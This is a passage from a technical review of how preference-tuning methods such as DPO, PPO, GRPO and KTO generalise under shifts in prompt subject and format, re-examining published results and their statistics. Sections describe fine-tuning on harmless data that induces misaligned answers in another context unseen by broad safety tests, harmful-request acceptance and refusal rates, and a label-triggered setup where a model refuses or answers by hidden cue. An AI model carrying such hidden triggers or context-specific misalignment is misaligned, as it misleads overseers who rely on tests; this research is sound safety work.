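| Reward model | Overall, UltraFeedback prompts | Overall, mixed prompts | GSM8K, UltraFeedback prompts | GSM8K, mixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
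| 13B, trained on UltraFeedback | 62.2 | 61.9 | 53.0 | 54.5 |
| 13B, trained on several datasets | 61.6 | 60.9 | 51.0 | 50.5 |
| 70B, trained on UltraFeedback | 62.8 | 62.4 | 58.0 | 56.5 |
| 70B, trained on several datasets | 61.8 | 61.1 | 51.5 | 52.0 |

Ivison and colleagues think UltraFeedback was already varied enough, so the new mix mainly took prompts away from other tasks. The same change lowered the scores of a model based on Llama 3 8B far more, from 65.8 to 58.9 overall and from 60.8 to 40.6 on reasoning.

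DPO can't use unlabelled prompts the way PPO can, which affects comparisons between the two methods. If a paper compares DPO trained on UltraFeedback with PPO that also ran on GSM8K training problems, the GSM8K test set is a transfer test for DPO and close to a matched test for PPO. A lead for PPO then reflects a real benefit of being able to use such prompts, but it is weak evidence of which method learned more from the preferences.

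### Explicit and implicit rewards

Whether unlabelled prompts help depends on the reward model, so it matters how well reward models generalise compared with DPO. Any DPO-trained model also defines a reward, the score $s_\theta$ in its loss. Researchers call this the implicit reward and call the output of a separate reward model the explicit reward. Both can rank two responses to the same prompt. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with 50% expected from guessing.

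Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B and tested five shifts between training and test data. The implicit reward's accuracy deficit averaged 3% across these shifts, with a maximum of 7%.

Three of the five shifts mixed several changes. The team trained on HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback or Chatbot Arena conversations and tested on the other two plus three further datasets. On unseen pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward was more accurate in 52.4% of comparisons, which is close to even. On the other datasets it was more accurate in 95.2%. In some cases the order reversed, as in these results (accuracy in percent):

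| Model and training data | Same dataset: implicit | Same dataset: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B, HH-RLHF | 75.3 | 71.7 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |

Changing the dataset also changes the prompts, the models that wrote the responses, and sometimes the annotators, since people labelled HH-RLHF while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. We can't tell from the results which of these caused the reversal. The pattern also has exceptions. Lin and colleagues list 15 combinations of training set and outside test set for Gemma-2B, and the implicit reward was ahead in four of them, by at most 1.3 points.

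The remaining two shifts vary prompts and responses separately. For the prompt-only shift, the team trained both rewards on Reddit posts from TL;DR and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same group of annotators had labelled both sets. For the response-only shift, the team trained on UltraFeedback and tested on its validation prompts, replacing the original responses with new ones from two versions of Llama 3 8B. GPT-4 labelled the new pairs using the original dataset's procedure.

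The explicit reward was more accurate under both shifts. But both tests used only Gemma-2B, and the paper shows the results as bar charts without exact values, so they are better evidence for the direction of the gap than for its size. The prompt-only test also doesn't fully isolate the change in prompts, because summaries of news articles necessarily differ from summaries of Reddit posts.

### New wording and new subjects

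Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer an explanation for the gap and also find a case where it reverses. (Yong Lin, first author of the 2024 paper, is a co-author.) They work out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to another prompt $\bar x$. For the explicit reward, the change is proportional to

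$$\big\langle h(\bar x, \bar y),\; h(x, y_w) - h(x, y_l) \big\rangle$$

where $h$ is the list of numbers by which the network represents a prompt and response together. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two such lists point in the same direction. The new response therefore gains reward if its representation resembles the preferred response more than the rejected one. These representations largely capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response usually gains as well.

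For the implicit reward, the corresponding formula compares individual tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Raising the score of the preferred response tends to raise the score of another response where their tokens match, but can lower it where they differ, even if the two responses mean the same thing. The derivation assumes that training leaves the representations unchanged, but the team's experiments did not enforce this.

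One experiment used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, with agreement as the preferred response. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the explicit reward's accuracy stayed at 100%, while the implicit reward's fell to about 2%.

They then trained both kinds of reward on UltraFeedback, using six models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The average accuracies, in percent, were:

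| Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback test set | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

The second row is consistent with the 2024 finding on response shift. The third row shows the opposite: the implicit reward scored 10 points higher after a change of subject. Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. When they trained on mathematics instead and tested on chat and code, both rewards were barely better than guessing, at 50.5% and 51.7%.

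The two papers disagree even on similar tests. Lin and colleagues also used RewardBench, a public collection of preference pairs for testing reward models. On its reasoning section, which is mostly code, Gemma-2B trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0% with the explicit reward and 71.7% with the implicit one. After training on Chatbot Arena data, the implicit reward scored higher, at 73.6% against 62.0%. Razin and colleagues used different models and included another mathematics dataset, RewardMATH, in their average, and either difference could explain part of the disagreement. There is now repeated evidence that implicit rewards do worse on reworded responses, along with an explanation of why. For new subjects, the evidence doesn't consistently favour either kind of reward.

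### Changing the responses instead of the prompts

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, report a result that looks like strong evidence that DPO is fragile under prompt shift. On APPS, a set of programming problems, they ran each method from two versions of CodeLlama-13B, which also served as the reference model. One was the pretrained model. The other had also gone through supervised fine-tuning, which brought it closer to the preference data. The scores are the share of problems that at least one of five generated programs solves:

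| Method | From the pretrained model | From the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.24% | 12.8% |
| PPO | 13.8% | 15.1% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to distribution shift, which in this experiment was a shift in responses rather than prompts. All four runs used APPS problems for both training and testing. The reference model changed, which changed how far the programs in the preference data were from those the model would write itself. PPO also had no learned reward model. It received a reward of 10 if a program passed all its test cases and 0 otherwise, so the experiment can't show how well a reward model generalises to new prompts.

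The two starting models also differed in ability. Averaging the paper's other APPS results, weighted by the number of problems at each difficulty level, gives the fine-tuned model a score of about 12.7% before any preference training. The pretrained model scores about 8.5% with a few worked examples in its prompt. DPO therefore sharply lowered the pretrained model's score and barely changed the fine-tuned model's, while PPO raised both.

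A small example from the paper shows how DPO can go wrong on a prompt it has trained on. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the reference model gives the first two a probability of 50% each and never produces the third. The only preference pair ranks the first above the second. DPO's loss is lowest when the second response has zero probability, however the rest is split between the other two. A model that gives the first response 10% and the third 90% therefore minimises the loss, even though no one has judged the third. PPO's KL penalty rules this out, because it becomes infinite if the model can produce a response the reference model never would. DPO's loss permits this outcome, but actual training may not reach it.

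In another experiment, more relevant to prompts, they trained on only the basic helpfulness portion of HH-RLHF and scored the results with a separate reward model. Compared with training on the full dataset, PPO's score fell from 0.718 to 0.602 and DPO's from 0.615 to 0.544. The model scored 0.532 before preference training, so PPO kept about 38% of its improvement and DPO about 14%. But the smaller dataset also had fewer pairs and left out the preferences about harmlessness, so narrower prompt coverage is only one possible cause.

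### From reward accuracy to the model's behaviour

Accuracy measures whether a reward can correctly rank two existing responses. A win rate depends on the responses the model writes, and a model can rank well while being unable to write a good response. This can happen with DPO because its implicit reward, $s_\theta$, depends only on how far a response's probability has moved from the reference model's.

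Training that makes a correct response ten times as probable may rank it above every wrong response. But if the reference model produced that response one time in a billion, the trained model still produces it only one time in a hundred million.

Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with a puzzle whose solution is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. The implicit reward scored the correct route above the incorrect one in 99.3% of unseen pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward. However, the trained model used to compute the implicit reward generated no correct routes.

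With explicit rewards, too, a better reward model does not reliably produce a better trained model. When Ivison and colleagues trained their 13B reward model on several datasets instead of UltraFeedback alone, its RewardBench score rose from 61.0 to 79.8, but the overall score of the model trained with it using PPO fell from 62.2 to 61.6. Better reward models did help when used to pick the best of 16 responses from the starting model, where the gain rose from 5.8 points with the original reward model to 10.3 with a 70B one trained on UltraFeedback. Yet using that 70B model in PPO improved the overall score by only 0.6 points, mostly through mathematics.

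Training depends on the gap between a reward's scores for two responses as well as on the reward's accuracy. Earlier work had shown that a larger gap helps reinforcement learning, and Razin and colleagues found that explicit rewards produce larger gaps. This held even on the mathematics and code pairs, where the explicit reward was less accurate.

Lin and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a better reward leads to a better model. They continued training Gemma-2B with iterative DPO, in which the model writes new responses, a reward ranks them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The new prompts differed from those used to train the reward. After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval was 13.9% with the explicit reward and 11.1% with the implicit one, up from 10.1% after ordinary DPO. With 805 test prompts, the 2.8-point gap between the two rewards is roughly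 1.7 standard errors if the results are treated as separate samples, so it is suggestive at best. The experiment also compares rewards for labelling new data rather than training methods, since both models were trained with DPO.

The method with more accurate rewards doesn't always produce the better finished model, either. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on CNN/DailyMail articles, a shift similar to the one in the prompt-only test, and DPO's summaries did at least as well as PPO's. A 3% deficit in reward accuracy therefore can't be converted into a value of $g_d$. To measure $g_d$, researchers have to train a complete model with each method and test it on prompts about a different subject, as a 2026 comparison of five training objectives did.

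## What happened when researchers changed the subject of the test prompts

To measure the effect of domain shift, researchers train on one subject and test on both that subject and a new one. Rafailov and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on news articles in 2023. That same year, Robert Kirk and colleagues studied how RLHF generalises. According to *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), the Kirk study's main result was that PPO handled unfamiliar prompts better than SFT but gave less varied responses. Both early studies covered only a few methods, and larger comparisons followed in 2025 and 2026.

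### From Reddit posts to news articles

The broadest of these studies, *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), compared five methods on two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Three of the methods were DPO, PPO and GRPO. The fourth, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), learns from single responses marked as desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. The fifth, odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), adds a preference term to the ordinary fine-tuning loss and has no reference model.

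In the main experiment, the preferences were about summaries of Reddit posts, and the test prompts were unseen Reddit posts and CNN/DailyMail articles. GPT-5-nano acted as the judge and compared each summary with a human-written one. These are the win rates for Llama when both SFT and preference training used only Reddit data:

| Model | Reddit | News | Change from SFT, Reddit | Change from SFT, news |
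|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 45.0 | 16.0 | – | – |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 | – | – |
| DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | +30.3 | +22.0 |
| KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 | +21.5 | +15.0 |
| GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | +3.0 | +22.7 |
| PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.3 | +23.6 |

DPO leads GRPO by 27 points and PPO by 46 on Reddit posts, but trails both on news.

The paper has two DPO runs that used only Reddit data, and its labels for them are easy to confuse. The run in the table went through SFT first, as PPO and GRPO did. The paper's text calls it "source-only", while two follow-up tables list it as SFT followed by DPO. The other run skipped SFT and scored 85.2% on Reddit and 38.3% on news. Both runs scored higher than PPO and GRPO on Reddit and lower on news.

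With the properly matched run, though, DPO trails PPO by only 1.6 points on news and GRPO by only 0.7. The paper gives no error bars and doesn't report the number of test articles. If we treat the scores as independent samples, it would take about 7,300 articles for a 1.6-point gap to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, and about 39,000 for a 0.7-point gap. So DPO's large lead on Reddit clearly disappeared on news, but DPO may not be worse than PPO or GRPO there.

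DPO, GRPO and PPO all started from the same SFT model. The last two columns of the table show that all three improved by 22 to 24 points on news, the new subject. On Reddit, the training subject, DPO gained 30 points, GRPO gained 3 and PPO lost 15. These figures suggest that DPO learned much more than the others about the training subject and about as much about the new one. Karouzos and colleagues instead conclude that DPO and other offline methods, which learn from a fixed set of responses, are brittle under domain shift.

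The paper's main measure, the generalisation gap, hides this. The gap is the win rate on the training subject minus the win rate on the new subject. The pretrained model already had a gap of 29.0 points before preference training, so the gaps of 31.8 for DPO and 3.8 for GRPO are weaker evidence against DPO than they appear. The two win rates also have different baselines, since the judge compares the model's output with Reddit summaries in one case and news highlights in the other. And a method can shrink its gap by learning less about the training subject.

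PPO optimised the model for Reddit preferences, yet the model scored 15 points lower on Reddit after PPO than before it, and slightly lower than the pretrained model. Karouzos and colleagues put this down partly to PPO's well-known training instability. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiment, DPO led PPO by about 4 points on Reddit posts, compared with 46 here. The judge and the starting model were different, but much of the 46-point lead probably reflects a PPO run that went badly. GRPO is a better comparison than PPO because it improved on the SFT model on both subjects.

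### The same comparison after different fine-tuning

The team also varied the SFT stage. Some models learned from news summaries, or from a mixture of news and Reddit summaries, before preference training on Reddit. The win rates were:

| Base model | SFT data | DPO: Reddit | DPO: news | GRPO: Reddit | GRPO: news | PPO: Reddit | PPO: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Reddit | 89.9 | 58.1 | 62.6 | 58.8 | 44.3 | 59.7 |
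| Llama | Both | 87.7 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 60.7 | 62.5 | 58.1 |
| Llama | News | 67.8 | 56.8 | 60.1 | 63.1 | 45.1 | 60.1 |
| OLMo | Both | 87.8 | 66.9 | 72.5 | 55.9 | 46.3 | 42.9 |
| OLMo | News | 91.0 | 60.4 | 68.1 | 52.1 | 46.4 | 43.0 |

The ranking reverses most clearly for Llama after SFT on news, where DPO beats GRPO by 7.7 points on Reddit prompts but loses by 6.3 on news prompts. Both gaps would pass the usual threshold with as few as 500 prompts in each test set. But DPO leads on both subjects in three of the five rows. With OLMo after SFT on the same news data, it beats GRPO by 23 points on Reddit prompts and 8 on news prompts.

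When OLMo was trained only on Reddit data, DPO's win rates on Reddit and news were within a point of each other, while GRPO's fell from 51.1% to 42.8%. Llama showed the opposite pattern. A reader who saw only the OLMo results would conclude that GRPO is the method that over-specialises.

Small changes to the SFT stage matter a lot. Llama reached 56.8% on news after SFT on news summaries and DPO on Reddit preferences. Adding a round of SFT on Reddit summaries between those two steps raised the figure to 65.6%, which is higher than GRPO's 63.1%, although GRPO didn't get the extra step. So the clearest reversal in the table might disappear after a training change unrelated to the choice between DPO and GRPO.

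All the win rates also depend on one judge, GPT-5-nano. Karouzos and colleagues checked it against human annotators on 60 pairs of answers from each of two question forums. Individual annotators agreed with it on 62% to 80% of pairs, and with each other about as often. The researchers ran no such check for summaries, the task where the reversal appeared, and instead cite earlier studies that checked a different judge, GPT-4.

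### From engineering to cooking

A second experiment used preferences from the Reddit forum AskEngineers for training and tested transfer on AskCulinary, which has the same question-and-answer format. Most generalisation gaps were small, and Karouzos and colleagues describe helpfulness on this task as largely invariant to domain shift.

SFT and DPO on engineering questions raised Llama's win rate on engineering from 54.6% to 60.7%, but almost none of that improvement carried over to cooking, where the win rate went from 61.4% to 61.5%. The final scores are close because the pretrained model was already better at cooking, so they are weak evidence that training on one subject helps with another. The 6-point gain on engineering was also small, which left little to transfer, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a large difference between methods.

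The judge's criteria may have mattered too. Asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, a model trained on engineering answers explained that they soak up fat and stop it smoking. The standard judge rated such answers as helpful. The team then tried a judge with instructions to favour a professional culinary style and mark down engineering jargon:

| Llama's training | Standard judge | Culinary judge |
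|---|---|---|
| SFT on engineering | 60.1 | 57.1 |
| SFT on cooking | 64.9 | 61.5 |
| SFT and DPO on engineering | 61.5 | 57.6 |
| SFT on both, DPO on engineering | 58.8 | 60.9 |

The researchers take the engineering models' drop of 3 to 4 points as a sign that the standard judge had missed a mismatch in style. However, the model fine-tuned on real cooking answers also dropped by 3.5 points, so the culinary judge may give lower scores to the informal style of Reddit answers, whatever their subject. The order of the last two rows does change with the judge, even though the prompts and the two models are the same.

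### From cybercrime to violence

The third experiment used pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful requests in which annotators marked the safer of two responses. The models trained on requests about cybercrime, and the transfer test used requests about violence and physical harm. OpenAI's moderation system took the place of the usual judge, and the safety score is the share of responses it did not flag.

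Two of the OLMo runs switched rank when the test subject changed. DPO after SFT on both subjects scored 82.7% on cybercrime and 65.7% on violence, while KTO without SFT scored 74.5% on cybercrime and 76.5% on violence. A team choosing between these two models would pick DPO based on the matched test and KTO based on the transfer test.

The runs also differ in their SFT data, so the reversal should not be attributed to KTO's loss. When KTO had the same mixed SFT stage as DPO, it scored 65.0% on violence, almost the same as DPO. SFT had an even larger effect on Llama, where KTO alone reached 70.5% on violence, but only 35.5% when SFT on cybercrime examples came first.

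### Making labels for the new subject

Karouzos and colleagues also tested a remedy called pseudo-labelling, in which a stronger "teacher" model supplies preferences for a subject where no one has collected any. The teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three summaries of each news article. Each became the preferred response in a pair, with the original human-written summary as the rejected one. The researchers then used this data for both SFT and preference training of the smaller models.

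Llama's win rate on news rose to 78.5% with DPO, 80.2% with GRPO, 82.4% with ORPO and 83.0% with KTO. SFT on the teacher's summaries alone reached 83.4%, so preference training added nothing to the win rate. On the cooking questions, pseudo-labelling raised Llama from around 60% to between 72% and 76%. In the safety experiment, every method except PPO scored above 95% on violence with Llama. OLMo was less consistent. SFT on the teacher's responses brought it to 95.6%, and DPO on the corresponding pairs then lowered it to 63.1%.

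These gains provide little evidence about how well preferences generalise from one subject to another. Once the training prompts include news articles, the news test is a matched test set. The scoring also closely resembles the training. The models learned to prefer the teacher's style to the human summaries, and the win rate measures how often the judge prefers the model's summary to a human one. In a sample of 200 pairs, the same judge had already preferred the teacher's summary 96.5% of the time.

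To find out whether the subject or the teacher's quality was responsible, the team had the same teacher write summaries of Reddit posts and trained Llama on those:

| Training data | SFT: Reddit | SFT: news | DPO: Reddit | DPO: news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Reddit data | 59.6 | 36.1 | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| Teacher's Reddit summaries | 72.4 | 44.2 | 90.5 | 62.9 |
| Teacher's news summaries | 95.7 | 83.4 | 95.8 | 78.5 |

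With DPO, training on better summaries of Reddit posts added 4.8 points on news, and having the teacher summarise news instead added another 15.6. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the subject of the data accounts for most of the benefit. But on Reddit posts, SFT on the teacher's news summaries scored 23 points higher than SFT on its Reddit summaries, the opposite of what we would expect if matching the subject were the main cause. Something else about the news data must have helped, and the paper doesn't identify it. Quantity is an unlikely explanation, because cutting the news data to a tenth lowered DPO's news score by only 1.4 points and raised KTO's by 1.4.

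Pseudo-labelling also made the responses more alike. The team sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and scored how much the 16 differed in meaning. The score was one minus the average cosine similarity between numerical representations of the summaries, so a score near 0 means that the summaries mean nearly the same thing.

| Training data | SFT | DPO | KTO | ORPO | GRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
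| Original Reddit data | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| Teacher's news summaries | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.22 |

The models trained with GRPO and PPO kept more variety in their summaries, perhaps because these methods train on the model's own responses. The other models often followed a fixed pattern that began with "The article discusses", whether the article was about food, a Greek island or football. Such stock phrases appeared in about 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries, close to the teacher's rate, compared with about 0.2% of the human ones. The judge compares one summary at a time with a reference, so the win rate can't measure repetition across summaries. This repetition may not matter much for news summaries, but it would for creative writing.

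### From school mathematics to harder problems

Karouzos and colleagues found large gains on the new subject, but Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, found almost none. Li trained versions of Qwen 2.5 on GSM8K's 7,473 training problems in school mathematics, using preference pairs that the model itself generated. The matched test was GSM8K's test set of 1,319 problems. The transfer tests were MATH, which has 5,000 competition problems, and three general benchmarks of science questions and everyday reasoning.

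The table gives accuracy for the version with 1.5 billion parameters. SGRPO is Li's name for a form of GRPO that applies its loss to each token separately.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | General benchmarks, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 31.2 | – | 59.30 |
| SGRPO | 58.0 | 26.58 | 59.48 |
| SFT | 54.4 | 27.04 | 59.08 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 26.64 | 59.44 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 26.50 | 59.24 |
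| SimPO | 38.7 | 26.72 | 59.01 |

The best and worst methods are 19.3 points apart on GSM8K, 0.54 on MATH and 0.47 on the general benchmarks. Li also describes the ranking as inverting on MATH, where SimPO rises from last to second and SGRPO falls from first to fourth.

The spread between the methods did collapse, but the MATH results don't establish that their order reversed. At 27% accuracy on 5,000 problems, the standard error of one score is 0.63 points. The standard error of the gap between two methods is about 0.89 points if we treat them as separate samples, so the full 0.54-point spread is only 0.6 standard errors. The true error is smaller because both methods answered the same problems, but the correlation between their results would have to exceed 0.9 for even the top and bottom scores to differ significantly. Even that test is lenient, because it compares the most extreme pair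 of five, chosen after seeing the results. If all five methods were equally good and their errors independent, chance alone would produce a spread of about 1.5 points on average.

Out of 5,000 problems, SFT solved 27 more than DPO. SimPO solved only 7 more than SGRPO, and this is the supposed inversion. On GSM8K, by contrast, the gap between SGRPO and SimPO is about ten standard errors.

Li concludes that the choice of algorithm matters mainly within the training distribution. The general benchmarks support a narrower claim, that this brief training on school mathematics barely affected the abilities they test. All the trained models stayed within 0.3 points of the model's score before training, so these benchmarks can't be used to rank the methods. For MATH, we can't tell whether every method helped equally or none helped, because the comparison includes no score from before training.

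These results may differ from those of the summarisation experiments partly because the starting models were different. Li started with Qwen models already trained to follow instructions. Karouzos and colleagues started with pretrained models that were poor at summarising news, so almost any training in summarisation could help. How much the methods differ on a new subject depends on how much the model still has to learn about it, as well as on how different the subject is from the training prompts.

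Li's results also show a large reversal between model sizes on the same prompts. SimPO was the worst of these methods on GSM8K at 1.5 billion parameters, nearly 16 points behind SFT, but the best at 7 billion, with 85.8% against 76.4% for SFT. So when two papers disagree about which method is better, the reason can be a difference in model size, even if one of them tested on unfamiliar prompts.

### Harmful requests from three collections

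The ranking of two methods can also depend on the transfer test set. Janiak and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with DPO, PPO, KTO and ORPO on a mixture of general instructions and harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF. They tested safety on further prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and on prompts from BeaverTails and DataAdvisor, using Llama-3.1-70B as the judge.

One of their measures is the false acceptance rate, the share of harmful requests to which a model gives inappropriate or dangerous information. Lower is better. These are the rates in percent at a temperature of 0.1, a setting that makes responses nearly deterministic:

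| Test set | Prompts | SFT | DPO | PPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF (matched) | 2,465 | 17.4 | 1.9 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| BeaverTails (transfer) | 700 | 57.9 | 12.6 | 18.0 | 31.2 | 39.0 |
| DataAdvisor (transfer) | 1,000 | 91.4 | 2.6 | 0.4 | 37.1 | 50.1 |

DPO is safer than PPO on the matched set and on BeaverTails, but PPO is safer on DataAdvisor, where DPO has about 26 failures and PPO about 4. That difference is roughly four standard errors, so chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain it. But it almost vanishes at a temperature of 1.0, where the failure rates are 2.4% for DPO and 2.0% for PPO.

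Possible errors by the judge make the 2.2-point gap between DPO and PPO somewhat less certain. The judge agreed with human annotators on 98.4% of false-acceptance decisions, but the remaining 1.6% is not much smaller than the gap. The annotators also checked responses from four other models, not the ones in the table.

A model can get a low false acceptance rate by refusing everything, so Janiak and colleagues also measured the false rejection rate, the share of harmless requests that a model declines. PPO's rates at the low temperature were between 0% and 1.4%, about the same as DPO's or lower. Indiscriminate refusal therefore doesn't explain PPO's result on DataAdvisor.

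According to the paper, DPO was the safest method on both transfer sets by an overall safety score that combines false acceptances, false rejections and a broader rating of harmlessness. On DataAdvisor, however, PPO had fewer false acceptances, so which of the two looks safer there depends on the measure. Temperature changes only the size of PPO's lead.

The evidence for a reversal is much stronger for KTO and PPO. On the matched set, PKU-SafeRLHF, KTO accepted 4.5% of harmful requests and PPO accepted 6.1%. But KTO accepted 13 percentage points more than PPO on BeaverTails and 37 points more on DataAdvisor. The pattern was the same at the higher temperature. KTO's lead on the matched set is small, about 2.5 standard errors, and its deficits on the other two sets are much larger. Testing only on PKU-SafeRLHF would have favored KTO, even though it accepted more than a third of DataAdvisor's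 harmful requests.

The matched set differs somewhat from the training prompts, which may be part of the reason. The team selected training requests that had one safe and one unsafe response in the dataset, but selected test requests where both responses were safe. These test requests are probably easier to handle safely, and all five models did best or close to best on them. So the transfer sets may differ from the training prompts less than the comparison suggests, and the matched set may differ more.

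Conciseness also transferred unevenly. On the matched instructions, DPO and KTO often gave longer answers than the SFT model, while PPO tended to give shorter ones. On Reddit posts, the first prompts to really test summarisation, DPO's conciseness score rose by 5 points and KTO's by 11, while PPO's fell by 10. Evidently, a model that seems verbose on general instructions can still write a short summary when the prompt calls for one.

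### A failure outside both kinds of test

A model can get worse on a specific subject even when its results on matched tests and broad benchmarks look fine. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such failures in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*. They used only supervised fine-tuning, not preference training, and did not compare methods. Their results are therefore relevant to choosing test prompts, but not to whether DPO or PPO is better.

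The researchers fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on 1,000 harmless question-and-answer pairs from one context and tested them in another where the same behaviour is harmful. For example, one set of answers recommended keeping and sharing research data, which is good scientific practice, and its test questions were about app users' personal data. A second set covered selecting animals by sex in farming, and its test questions were about fairness between men and women at work. A third described risky behaviour by animals or soldiers, and its test questions asked for advice about people's physical safety.

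GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the responses were misaligned, meaning clearly at odds with human values. The table gives the range of misalignment rates across the four models, in percent:

| Test questions | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on the paired context |
|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 0.6–3.4 | 29.2–51.1 |
| Privacy | 0.2–2.4 | 11.9–31.2 |
| Physical safety | 6.3–25.8 | 17.0–31.4 |

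Misaligned answers appeared mostly in the paired context. Models trained on the farming examples, for instance, gave misaligned answers to between 3.6% and 8.9% of privacy questions. On three broader tests of alignment, no fine-tuning run produced a rate above 6.2%, and most rates were below 4%. A team that relied on those broad tests would probably have judged the models safe.

In the smallest Llama model, the misalignment rate on privacy questions rose by 28.8 points, but a benchmark with 2% privacy questions would dilute that to a rise of less than 0.6 points in the overall rate.

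Bakman and colleagues use "matched" in a different sense when they describe the affected pairs of contexts. They wrote their test questions to resemble the training questions in structure while changing what a good answer would be, so the questions form a transfer test set rather than unseen examples of the training domain. An ordinary matched test, with more questions about research data, would have shown a model giving sensible advice.

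Shared wording explains only part of the effect. When the researchers paraphrased the privacy questions to share as few words as possible with the originals, misalignment fell but stayed well above its level before fine-tuning. The models' internal representations explain the effect better. Before fine-tuning, the representations of a training question and a test question were almost as similar as those of two training questions. Fine-tuning then shifted the representations of both kinds of question in the same direction. When the researchers reduced this similarity during training, misalignment dropped in most settings. This fits Razin and colleagues' account of explicit rewards, in which training on one response also affects others with similar representations.

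The most practical result is that adding 50 good answers to privacy questions to the training data brought the rate back to where it had been before, while adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help with privacy. This fix requires knowing which subject to add. The researchers chose the three pairs of contexts themselves and used questions that another language model wrote to bring out the problem, so the rates don't measure how often it happens in ordinary training. However, the team also found a similar effect using 391 examples from Dolly, an existing public dataset. The examples asked the model to choose between harmless options such as vehicles, and training on them made it more willing to choose between job applicants by age, disability or religion. Training on 391 random examples from the same dataset had a smaller effect.

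## Changes in prompt format: templates, labels and tool use

Prompts on the same subject can differ in format. A request to move money between accounts might reach a model as a plain question, inside a long template, or with a list of software tools for making transfers. The formula for the effect of the test mix also applies to this kind of format shift, with $d$ standing for a format instead of a subject.

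### What models associate with form

The training data for an assistant usually comes from many datasets, each with its own purpose and style. A model can learn to connect a dataset's style with the behaviour in it. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traced several such connections in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published its training data. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in that data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. The finished model sometimes responds to formally worded requests with code the user didn't request.

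Two of their experiments changed only the style of the questions. In the first, they added LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, to ordinary maths problems. Tülu 3 then used a Python algebra library 50% more often, following a pattern in its training examples that contained LaTeX. It couldn't run the library, so it made up the output, and its accuracy fell. In the second, they rewrote 1,500 logic questions in the style of the data-extraction tasks from Tülu 3's training, which required answers like "yes" or "no". Its answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, trained by another developer, was barely affected, so the rewording changed how the two models compared.

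Both habits came from supervised fine-tuning, and the LaTeX habit persisted through later reinforcement learning on mathematics. Two preference-training methods applied to the same fine-tuned model start with the same habits, but one may strengthen a habit that the other weakens.

| What changes | What the model may have learned to associate with it |
|---|---|
| Chat template | Markers around each message go with an assistant's manner and its refusals; text without markers is something to continue |
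| System prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation | A particular wording goes with the role or degree of caution in the examples that used it |
| Number of turns | An opening message calls for a complete answer; a later one calls for a correction or a short addition |
| Multiple choice or free text | Lettered options call for a single letter; an open question calls for an explanation |
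| Conversation or tool use | A conversation is a place to decline requests; a list of tools means there is a task to carry out |

The entries for turns and multiple choice are plausible guesses. Tülu 3's short answers to logic questions are indirect evidence for the multiple-choice entry, but Murray and colleagues tested only single-turn prompts. Answer format can also affect scoring. For example, a strict GSM8K checker may reject a correct answer because of how the model wrote it.

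In multi-turn tests such as MT-Bench, the second question follows the model's own first answer, so models trained with different methods no longer receive the same prompt. A researcher can make the prompts match by giving both models the same first answer, but then each has to continue a conversation that it might never have produced.

### Identical questions under two labels

In the cleanest demonstration of format shift, the prompts differ by one letter. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, took multiple-choice questions from ARC-Easy, a set of school science problems, and placed either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B" above each one. They then trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, as follows:

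1. They defined two patterns of behaviour, or policies. "Alice" answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B. "Bob" does the reverse. Every response begins with one of the names, which shows which policy produced it.
2. They wrote four responses to each of 375 questions, one for every combination of policy and label. This made 1,500 examples.
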